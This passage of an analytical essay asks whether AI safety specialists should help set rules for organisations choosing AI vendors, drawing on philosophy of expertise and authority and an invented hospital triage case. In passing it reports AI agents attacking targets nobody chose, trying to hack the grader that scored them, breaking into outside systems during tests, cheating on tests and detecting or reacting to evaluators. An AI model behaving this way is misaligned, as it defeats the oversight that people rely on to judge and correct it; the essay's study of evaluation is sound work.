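# Should AI safety expertise give a say over which AI vendors organisations choose? Authority, self-interest and the assurance business

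## Who chooses AI vendors, who advises them and who is paid

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence, such as hospitals, banks and ministries, seldom train their own models. They buy from an AI vendor, a company that supplies a model, a product built on one, or help in using one. Some vendors are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general models, and many others rely on a frontier developer's models. Whoever signs the contract for the buyer has to judge how likely the system is to cause harm, usually with little information.

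AI safety specialists work to find, measure or reduce harm from AI, from bad advice to a single patient up to severe damage by advanced models. Some offer to judge vendors on a buyer's behalf, and others want to write the standards that buyers use. Together these activities are called AI assurance, which is a fast-growing business. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper that draws on interviews with 15 people who know the field, follows the British government in defining assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems.

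Two claims about these specialists are in dispute. The first is that they should set the standards buyers follow, because they know things about AI systems that buyers do not know and cannot easily learn. The second is that the first claim serves the people who make it, since a rule that every hospital must obtain an outside evaluation before it buys would require every hospital to hire an evaluator. Both claims can be true. A surgeon who recommends an operation and earns a fee for performing it may be right about the operation, but the patient cannot tell from the recommendation alone, because a wish for the fee would lead to the same one.

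### What a buyer of AI decides

An organisation choosing an AI vendor picks a product and, often without much thought, the underlying model and the company whose training methods shaped it. The organisation also decides what the system may do without a person's approval, which data it may see, who monitors it after launch and who bears the losses when it goes wrong.

A buyer can test payroll software on last month's payroll and expect the same calculation to give the same result later. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay on the assurance trade by Fathom, an organisation that wants more independent checking of AI, lists three properties that make AI systems harder to evaluate. First, they are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can give different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance, so a system that passed its tests last month may behave differently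 today. Second, they are opaque. An auditor can read the code of conventional software, but with many AI systems such an inspection won't show how the model reaches its answers, and an evaluator's level of access determines which methods they can use. Third, many are autonomous and act over long chains of decisions. To judge an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that processes insurance claims, an evaluator has to follow whole sequences of steps, including those where something unexpected happens halfway.

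AI differs from ordinary cloud software in degree. Customers cannot read the code of ordinary cloud software either, and its updates also break things. But the maker of a payroll program can usually predict what it will do with a given input, while the maker of a large language model often cannot, so the AI buyer's ignorance comes partly from the vendor's.

One buyer's experience with a model is also weak evidence for another buyer, because the same model can fail in different ways when it is used for customer service, loan decisions or clinical recommendations. A bank's good results, for example, are weak evidence that the model will work well in a hospital. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that even the same product needs a different evaluation when the vendor markets it to people under 18 instead of adults.

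Buyers who cannot judge an AI vendor can hire an adviser, but then they have to judge the adviser. Shea Brown, the founder of the assurance firm BABL AI, said of clients, "They can't really tell who's legitimate". According to Fathom, a very large company that wants an evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names, and the credentials that exist often prove little. Everyone quoted in Fathom's essay works for a firm that sells evaluation, audit or compliance services, so they are describing a need that their own firms are paid to meet. Brown's claim is still easy to believe, because Brown is admitting that outsiders have no good way to tell BABL AI from a worse competitor.

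### A hospital group and its consultancy

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group wants a triage assistant, a program that reads what patients report on arrival and suggests how urgently a clinician should see them. Two vendors bid. Vendor A builds on a frontier developer's newest model and switches to each new version as it comes out. Vendor B keeps one older model for the length of the contract and charges more. Each vendor presents accuracy figures from its own tests, which used different patients and different definitions of an urgent case.

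The group's purchasing staff know how to buy scanners and beds, but for the AI assistant they hire a safety consultancy, which advises on AI risk for a fee. The consultancy also sells a monitoring subscription, which compares the assistant's suggestions with clinicians' later decisions and raises an alarm when the two start to diverge.

Suppose the consultancy recommends Vendor A, with monitoring. Vendor A's newer model may well be better at spotting a stroke, and it needs monitoring because it changes with every release. The consultancy would also find it easier to sell monitoring for this model than for Vendor B's fixed one. Nobody at the hospital group can tell from the recommendation which of these considerations produced it, and the consultants may not know either.

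The case is invented, but its setting is realistic. ECRI, an American organisation that tests medical devices for hospitals, has put AI at or near the top of its warnings for several years. Its *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* lists the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026.

### Five roles that one firm may combine

The consultancy in the example fills two of at least five roles. An adviser tells the buyer what to choose. An evaluator tests a system or a developer's practices and reports the results, without necessarily judging whether they are good enough. An auditor or certifier checks a system or company against criteria set in advance and gives an opinion that outsiders may rely on. A standard-setter writes those criteria. A seller of repairs supplies remedies such as monitoring, staff training or a rebuilt system.

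People in the trade use these words loosely. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complained to Fathom that when someone says "AI audit" it is "almost impossible to know what we're actually talking about", because it might be a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes. Groves and colleagues say many people use "audit" as a synonym for assurance in general. In their glossary, certification recognises a professional's competence, and accreditation is a check, generally by an official body, on the organisation that provides the assurance. A buyer can easily mistake one for another. If the hospital group's consultant holds a certificate, the consultant has probably passed an examination, but the triage assistant may not have been examined at all.

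A second set of terms describes the assessor's distance from the company under review. In first-party assurance, as Groves and colleagues define it, a company assesses its own products, as both vendors did with their accuracy figures. A second-party assessor has a contract with the company it assesses, while a third-party assessor does not. They add that the line between the last two is often unclear in practice and that people sometimes call either one an "independent audit". The hospital group's consultancy counts as a third party because it has no contract with either vendor, yet it has an obvious conflict of interest, meaning a secondary interest that could distort a judgement on which others rely. The terms don't capture this conflict because it comes from the consultancy's own monitoring service rather than from ties to either vendor.

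Some of the overlap between roles is hard to avoid in a young field. Auditors of company accounts work to published accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for most AI products. The evaluator therefore has to agree with the client on what a good result would be before testing for it, and so helps to set the standard as well as apply it. "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good", Chowdhury told Fathom.

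Other overlaps are commercial choices. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the consulting firm Accenture formed a joint business group to help companies deploy Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Nine months later Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models. Fortune (2026) reported that KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced an alliance in May 2026 to build Claude into Digital Gateway, its platform for serving clients. A KPMG client who asks which AI vendor to choose is therefore asking a firm whose own platform runs on one of the candidates. The advice may still be excellent, and a firm that works with a model every day learns things about it that a detached observer will not.

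Combining roles does less harm when all of them serve the same party. ECRI says it devises its own test criteria, runs the tests, publishes ratings, and offers hospitals consulting and incident investigations (*Independent Device Evaluation*). It says it refuses gifts, advertising and consulting work from device and drug companies (*Manufacturers*). These restrictions are at least specific enough for a hospital to ask about.

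### Four payers

The developer, the buyer, a donor or the state may pay for this work. Anthropic, a developer, paid for Accenture's evaluation of it, while ECRI is close to being buyer-funded. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, relies mainly on donations. The state funds the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government.

| Who pays | Example | What it does | What the assessed company still supplies |
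|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Accenture | Tests Anthropic's models and safeguards | Money and inside access |
| Buyer | ECRI | Rates medical devices for member hospitals | Devices on free loan |
| Donor | METR | Assesses advanced models and their risks | Access and free use of models |
| State | AI Security Institute | Tests leading models before release | Access to unreleased models |

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The work includes red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weak points. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government money would be better, but says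 that neither exists yet, according to the same report. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is a customer, a business partner and a paid contractor of the company it evaluates.

The buyer-pays row needs a small qualification. ECRI's *Advantages of Working with the Device Evaluation Program* states that manufacturers pay nothing to participate and that only members of certain programmes can read the results, which suggests that hospitals' fees cover much of the cost. About half the hospitals in the United States and Canada use the evaluations. Engineers draft criteria, invite clinicians and manufacturers to comment on them, apply the same tests to every device and award one to five stars. Manufacturers see the draft before publication and may object to it. They need permission to quote the findings in advertisements, and ECRI issues no certificate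 for them to print on packaging.

Organisations funded by donors have fewer commercial ties, but they still have some. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" (the units in which developers meter model use) from those companies. It also receives some public money, from the AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office, so the donor and state rows overlap.

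The AI Security Institute is a state body and needs no customers, but it still depends on the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make developers hand over their models and relies on their goodwill. ECRI has an advantage that the other three lack. If a manufacturer declines to take part, ECRI can rent the device, buy one, or test it in a hospital that already owns it, whereas nobody can rent an unreleased AI model from a third party.

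Who funds an evaluator also tends to determine who reads its findings. ECRI's ratings go to members, METR publishes its research for anyone, and the AI Security Institute exists chiefly to inform governments. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a developer should see or how they should report. Paying for advice does not guarantee that it is disinterested. For example, the invented hospital group pays its consultancy in full, but the consultancy still has a subscription to sell.

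### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 AI models that were supposed to be taking tests got into real systems outside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an episode involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. He committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He likened them to the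 supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. Other developers soon pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. By mid-October a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation should cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which would turn a voluntary market for specialists' judgement into a compulsory one. All of these measures concern the conduct of developers. An evaluator inside the company that trained the model underlying Vendor A's assistant may never examine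 whether the assistant will notice a stroke in a crowded waiting room.

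## What AI safety specialists know that a buyer needs

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has a large store of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputation for expertise doesn't make someone an expert, and neither does knowing slightly more than a badly informed public. For a hospital group that wants a triage assistant, the useful question is whether a specialist can predict the assistant's mistakes more reliably than the purchasing staff could, even if nobody has examined the system before.

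### What safety specialists can test

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that would help someone cause serious harm. SecureBio's virology test, for example, covers laboratory troubleshooting so difficult that human experts score 22.1%, according to Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* (2026). Testers also measure resistance to misuse by trying to get a model to ignore its safeguards, which is a large part of the AI Security Institute's work. Specialists also look for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims that nobody gave it, because they fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Apollo, a research group, checks whether a model can deceive its operators and disable oversight when told to.

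Specialists also examine how a developer runs its own safety work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' written reasoning, and reviewed unpublished evidence from the companies. It assessed what harm AI agents could do inside those companies, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the public version.

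METR's time-horizon test, the source of a widely shared graph, is a good example of how specialists measure a capability. METR records how long human testers take on each of a large set of tasks and uses that time as the measure of the task's length and difficulty. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described the general procedure for testing a model in the AXRP interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Evaluators first run the model on practice tasks and fix spurious failures, such as a broken connection to a tool, that would make it look less capable than it is. They then run it on the real test tasks, watching for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. A model usually completes the shortest tasks and fails more often as they get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

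The time horizon of the best models doubled every four months on METR's original graph, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

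A time horizon can help a hospital decide how much an agent may do without approval. A model that completes longer tasks by itself can also go further wrong before anyone notices, so an agent built on it needs tighter limits. But the steepest gains have come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can use a time horizon to work out how often a triage assistant will mistake a stroke for a migraine. Tests can also become too easy. Torchbearer Community notes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 100% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, so Cybench can no longer show which of two very strong models is better at hacking.

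### What the hospital group has to find out

Most of the hospital group's own questions are about other things. It needs to know whether the assistant does the job, and how often it will be wrong with the group's own patients, who may be older than the patients in the vendor's tests or speak other languages. It needs to know where the patients' data goes, what everything will cost, and what staff should do when the service goes down. It also needs to know whether an attacker could get in through the assistant, and whether the underlying model could do harm outside the hospital.

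Government testing leaves most of this list to the buyer. The business publication Raconteur points out that the AI Security Institute does not assess what a model will do in a particular organisation or industry, or give guidance on deploying it safely. It compares the institute to a body that issues safety standards for power tools, under which a buyer who drills into a live cable is still liable. The comparison slightly understates the risk of AI, because an AI model, unlike a drill, can change after the sale.

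| Buyer's question | What safety specialists can offer | Who answers the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do the job? | Very little | Clinicians, in a trial |
| How often will it be wrong here? | Part of the answer: test design and monitoring | Clinicians and analysts, using the hospital's own cases |
| Does it protect patients' data? | Part of the answer: whether an attacker can extract data from the model | Data protection officers and lawyers |
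| What will it cost? | Nothing | Finance and purchasing staff |
| Will the service keep running? | Very little | IT staff and contract lawyers |
| Can an attacker exploit it? | A good answer for the model, a weaker one for the hospital's network | The hospital's security team |
| Could the model do harm elsewhere? | A fair answer on misuse, a poor one on loss of control | Governments, in part |

Specialists in severe risk do best on questions that have the same answer for every buyer. No hospital can find out whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen, and it would be wasteful for a thousand hospitals to try when one competent tester can do it for all of them. An AI tool's error rate in a particular waiting room has to be measured there, although someone who tests AI for a living will probably design a better trial than a clinician who has never run one.

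### Working outside one's field

The choice between Vendor A and Vendor B is what *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) calls a hybridized question, one that needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Here, those fields include at least AI evaluation, emergency medicine and contract law. An epistemic trespasser is an expert who passes judgement in a field where they lack competence. Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, a double Nobel laureate who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. A safety specialist trespasses on emergency medicine by telling a hospital which assistant to buy based on red-teaming alone, and an emergency physician also trespasses by picking the same product after a pleasant demonstration.

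Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks each will usually fail. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is plainly untrue of emergency medicine. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. Sometimes it does. If a tester can get Vendor A's assistant to reveal patients' records just by asking, no fact about strokes will make that assistant acceptable. But such decisive evidence is rare in questions that people are still arguing about.

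The remaining defence is that skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne cites a psychology experiment, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, in which boys shot a BB gun at a target under water. Some of them had first heard an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Knowing the principle helped them in a new situation, though a very similar one. A red-teamer who understands why odd wording confuses a language model may well foresee trouble with patients who describe their symptoms oddly, but still won't know which of the assistant's mistakes a triage nurse would catch anyway. Ballantyne adds that people whose skills fail to transfer often believe they have succeeded.

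There are objections to the idea of epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is awkward for AI safety because the field is young, and the people who arrived first could draw the boundaries around themselves and call every critic a trespasser. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided the trespasser knows when and to whom to defer.

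A specialist can follow that advice quite easily in a report to the hospital. Ballantyne allows experts to make conditional claims without trespassing, such as "if clinicians can tolerate this rate of missed strokes, Vendor A is the better choice". The hospital's own clinicians then decide whether they can tolerate that rate.

### Two consultancies that disagree

Suppose the hospital group asks for a second opinion. The first consultancy recommended Vendor A with monitoring, but the second prefers Vendor B because its model will not change during the contract. Goldman discusses this problem of a layperson facing rival experts and lists five kinds of evidence that might help.

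The hospital can listen to the consultancies' arguments, though many of the claims will be esoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that only an expert can check them. A claim about how an update alters a model's behaviour is one example. The purchasing staff can check other claims themselves, such as how many times Vendor A changed its model last year. They can also bring the two consultancies together and see whether each has an answer to the other's objections. If the second asks how the first would retest the assistant after each release, and the first has nothing to say, that is a sign of weaker expertise even to people who couldn't judge the answer. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice in debating.

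It can ask whether other experts agree. Most people would count heads, and Goldman shows when that goes wrong. Say that firm X recommends Vendor A and firm Y agrees. Y's agreement is additional evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X recommends A, and A is safer) > P(Y agrees | X recommends A, and A is not safer).

Y's agreement with X is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose every firm picks the safer vendor seven times out of ten and the hospital starts undecided. The first two consultancies contradict each other, so their advice cancels out. A third firm that ran its own tests and prefers Vendor A raises the probability that A is safer to 70%, and a fourth that did the same raises it to about 84%. If both instead follow the first consultancy, the probability stays at 50%, however many more firms follow it too.

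Many people in AI safety share teachers, funders and assumptions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A shared background makes experts' agreement weaker evidence about, say, the probability of a catastrophe, but it casts much less doubt on a test result that someone outside the movement can reproduce.

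Credentials and other experts' opinions of the two firms are another kind of evidence. In Goldman's view, a credential mostly shows that the certifier agrees with the holder about methods and basic facts, so it is worth only as much as the certifier's own knowledge. Goldman cites a critique of the mental health profession, which had plenty of credentials and, according to the critic, doubtful expertise. In AI assurance, the hospital would have to find out what, if anything, each certifier has been right about.

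The consultancies' interests also matter. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The first consultancy sells monitoring. If the second has nothing similar at stake, and the hospital has no other way to choose between them, then by Goldman's reasoning it should trust the second.

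The last kind of evidence, which Goldman thinks may be the best, is each expert's track record. A layperson cannot predict an eclipse but can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. The hospital can likewise ask each consultancy for dated predictions from earlier contracts and phone the clients to learn what happened. The predictions should be specific, such as "It will under-rate strokes in patients who report only dizziness", because a vague one like "some errors will occur" can easily be right by luck. However, few AI consultancies have existed long enough to have much of a record, and a firm that can choose which old predictions to show will show the ones that came true.

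A 2024 reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing the experts in this way. That may be right for a patient with a week to decide. But a hospital group can make phone calls and demand documents. It can also try both products, an option not open to Goldman's juror, who has to decide between two expert witnesses on what they say in court.

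### Where experience produces skill

Consultants often judge systems by a feel they cannot fully explain. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when to trust such judgements. They expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of professionals and Gary Klein their successes, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who forecast long-term political events do not, and in one large study they did no better than newspaper readers.

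By these conditions, AI safety specialists are skilled at some things and probably not at others. Someone who tries to break a model's safeguards learns within seconds whether an attempt worked and can try hundreds of times a day, so their intuitions about where a system is weak deserve some trust. Someone who predicts whether next year's models will escape human control has never seen a clear case of either outcome to learn from. The hospital's question falls between these two. Monitoring data will show within months whether Vendor A's assistant is getting worse, but consultants learn from it only if somebody sends them the data, and they usually leave when the contract ends.

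Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. One of their examples is financial auditors, who are good with hard data such as money owed by customers but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The danger is that the auditor feels equally sure in both cases. Confidence comes largely from how well the pieces of a story fit together, so the hospital can learn very little from a consultant's certainty about Vendor A.

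Klein's own remedy for overconfidence is a free exercise called a "premortem", in which the project team imagines that its plan has already failed badly and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. A triage nurse may well think of a reason that is on neither consultancy's list.

### How mature the methods are

Of the questions in the table, safety specialists are supposed to understand harm from the most advanced models best, but this is also where their methods are least settled. Ajeya Cotra, who contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, wrote in September 2026 that the science of loss-of-control risk is "to put it generously, nascent". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks,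 but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. The developers' safety claims are also too vague to confirm or refute.

Cotra concludes that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers. Evaluators should first produce much more evidence, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding inventive ways to test them, and should publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the developers. METR's report on the incident included an appendix on its methods, but not the prompts or the code. Cotra is asking for more of the work that organisations like METR do, but the argument is bad for anyone selling a finished product. If Cotra is right, a consultancy that offers the hospital a certificate that Vendor A's underlying model will stay under human control is certifying something that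 nobody yet knows how to measure.

Other reporting from 2026 found problems with more ordinary tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that evaluators sometimes get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often have to share one connection to the model, which limits how much each of them can use it, and good tests of hacking skill are becoming too expensive to build. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to detect when they are being tested.

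In August researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the experiment, in which the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented to the model. When the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models' answers were more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but evaluators have lost one way of detecting them, because older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person and newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

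The hospital has a similar problem, since an assistant might respond differently to a tidy test case than to a frightened patient's message. But the hospital has an advantage over the evaluators because it will see what the assistant does with real patients. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. By that rule, a team assessing a triage assistant needs someone who has done triage.

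### Whether an imperfect test beats a guess

Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that the hospital group has to decide whether to buy, and that the alternative to an imperfect test is often a salesperson's slides. Research on prediction supports them up to a point. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. The rules were often wrong too. They did better largely because they used weak evidence consistently, while people often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice.

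This argument directly supports tests, and only indirectly the people who run them. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* draws on studies suggesting that, under uncertainty, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. If that is even roughly right, the hospital should pay a specialist to build and run a good comparison, and give much less weight to the specialist's overall impression of the vendors. The specialist could run both assistants on the same thousand past arrivals, whose outcomes the hospital already knows, using one definition of an urgent case. This would be far from perfect, but much better than relying on the vendors' own figures.

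According to Kahneman and Klein, a mechanical rule needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. The hospital has the first two. But conditions may not stay stable, because Vendor A keeps replacing its model, so the group would have to repeat the comparison after each release. For loss of control, there isn't even a reliable measure of success.

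A test can also be worse than a guess, because if the least trustworthy model is the best at detecting a test, a good score could lead the buyer to the wrong vendor. Certification might also make nurses less careful about checking the assistant, since people tend to become less vigilant when an automatic system is in charge.

### The complaint about everyday harms

Some critics object more to the subject of the specialists' work than to its quality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. Some evidence supports this worry. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Raconteur interprets the new name as a move towards security and away from issues such as algorithmic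 bias. METR's Frontier Risk Report was about agents that deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. Neither the institute's work nor METR's report covers a patient whose needs the triage assistant underestimates because of an unfamiliar accent.

Specialists in catastrophic risk can fairly answer that few people can test whether a model would help with a biological weapon, while many others can check a triage tool for bias. The two kinds of work also overlap. The agents in the Hugging Face episode tried to hack the grader that scored them, and a hospital should worry about a milder form of the same fault, such as an assistant that shortens the queue by classing fewer patients as urgent. So the division of labour is reasonable in principle, but it fails when a vendor advertises that its model has passed "safety testing" and the buyer assumes this covers patient safety.

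Audits aimed at everyday harms can also fail. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

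## Does knowing more give a right to set rules for buyers?

Suppose the safety consultancy is right that Vendor A's triage assistant with monitoring is the safer choice. The hospital group may still buy from Vendor B, or buy nothing, and the consultants have no complaint so long as the group pays their fee. Some people in AI safety want specialists to have more power than this. They want buyers to follow standards that specialists write, and in some cases want the law to require it. Justifying this takes a further argument, because one person's greater knowledge of a subject doesn't determine what anyone else has to do.

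### Believing an expert and obeying one

Someone has epistemic authority when others have good reason to believe what they say on a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), which calls this theoretical authority, gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis. Someone with practical authority gives other people reasons to act by issuing directives. If a legislature with this authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers have a duty to obey it, and they would have had a duty to obey a limit of 50 if the legislature had chosen that instead.

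A hospital told that "Vendor A's assistant misses fewer strokes" can believe or doubt the claim, then weigh it against the price and the nurses' preferences. "No hospital may buy an assistant that has not passed our stroke test" is a directive. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a directive from a real authority preempts other reasons, meaning that it replaces them, at least within its scope, rather than being weighed alongside them. A purchasing manager who accepts a ban on untested assistants doesn't reconsider it each time a vendor offers a discount.

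### Raz's test

Robert Paul Wolff argued that people have a duty to judge for themselves what is right, and that anyone who obeys a command because it is a command breaks that duty. Raz replied that judging for oneself can lead to acting worse. Under his "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by trying to work out those reasons alone.

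The directives must rest on reasons that those subject to them already have. A hospital already has reason to protect its patients, so a standard that helps it do so could have authority over it. Someone who wrote the same standard to slow AI development worldwide would first have to show that the hospital also had reason to want that.

Authority of this kind can apply to some buyers and some questions but not others. A rural clinic with no data analyst may do much better by following a safety standard than by relying on its own judgment, while a teaching hospital that runs its own trials may do worse. The same hospital may have reason to defer on whether attackers can break the model's safeguards, but not on how long patients can wait. Raz also allowed that in some matters, such as choosing one's friends, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

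Raz thought securing coordination was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. This gives standard-setters a claim to authority that depends much less on superior knowledge. If all hospitals adopted one definition of an urgent case, they could compare Vendor A's accuracy figures with Vendor B's, and would benefit even if somebody knew of a slightly better definition.

A buyer can benefit from an expert's directives only by finding the expert. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, builds this into the test. Expertise gives someone authority only if the people who are to obey can pick out the expert more reliably than they can judge the underlying question, and usually a good deal more reliably, because the expert also makes mistakes. Some simple algebra illustrates the condition. Say a hospital would choose the safer vendor with probability q by itself. A real expert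 would do so with probability e and a poor adviser with probability f, and the hospital has a probability i of hiring a real expert. A policy of doing what the adviser says is worth adopting only if

i × e + (1 − i) × f > q.

Suppose an expert identifies the safer vendor 80% of the time and a poor adviser 50% of the time, and a hospital can only guess which is which. Following the adviser it picks then leads to the safer vendor 65% of the time. A clinic that would be right 60% of the time alone should follow the advice, but a hospital group that would be right 70% of the time should rely on its own judgement, even though the real expert is better than the group. The group should follow advice only if it can recognise the real expert more than two times in three. Shea Brown's remark that clients cannot tell who is legitimate therefore weakens the case for giving AI assurance firms authority,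 including the good ones.

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's version of this requirement, which says that people must be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz accepts that many readers found his whole account implausible and that it may look too thin.

Stephen Darwall's well-known objection to Raz closely fits the safety consultancy. Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following the adviser's instructions exactly. The adviser seems to pass Raz's test, yet has no standing to demand that the client comply, and a client who ignores the instructions has nothing to answer for. Raz could reply that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, since nobody has to pursue wealth. That reply works less well for a hospital, which must pursue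 its patients' safety. On Raz's view, then, a consultancy that did know better might have more authority over a hospital than the adviser has over the client. But Darwall would still be right that a hospital that ignores good advice does not have to answer to the consultancy, even if a patient dies and it has to answer to the patient's family and perhaps to a court.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that political decisions can be good or bad, and that some people judge them better than others. Even in medicine, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so a surgeon who is certain of the diagnosis still may not operate on someone who has refused.

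Estlund says that a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A qualified view need not be true, but some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, don't qualify. Even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, governments may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has it. In the same way, a hospital director may reasonably doubt that people who worry about AI escaping human control are experts on AI risk. Even if they are experts, on Estlund's view that doubt is enough to deny them the right to rule based on their expertise alone.

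The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Estlund in an online exchange, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". Estlund said in the same exchange, in *On Bosses* (2006), that he had never denied that legitimate bosses exist. Viehoff reports that other critics doubt anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. Raz's test draws the opposite objection. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's complaint that the test cannot rule out a rational, expert dictator, and treats this as a more potent criticism than the charge that Raz set no limits on what an authority may command.

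Estlund also thinks knowledge matters. His model is the jury trial. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to get the answer right. A verdict decided by coin toss would not bind anyone. The verdict is binding because the procedure is both fairly reliable and acceptable to the people under it, and a detective who happens to know the truth has no right to overrule it. For AI standards, this suggests that a committee that hears from hospitals, patients and vendors could have authority that even the best evaluator lacks.

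### The case for safety specialists

People who want specialists to set standards for buyers rely on an argument with four premises:

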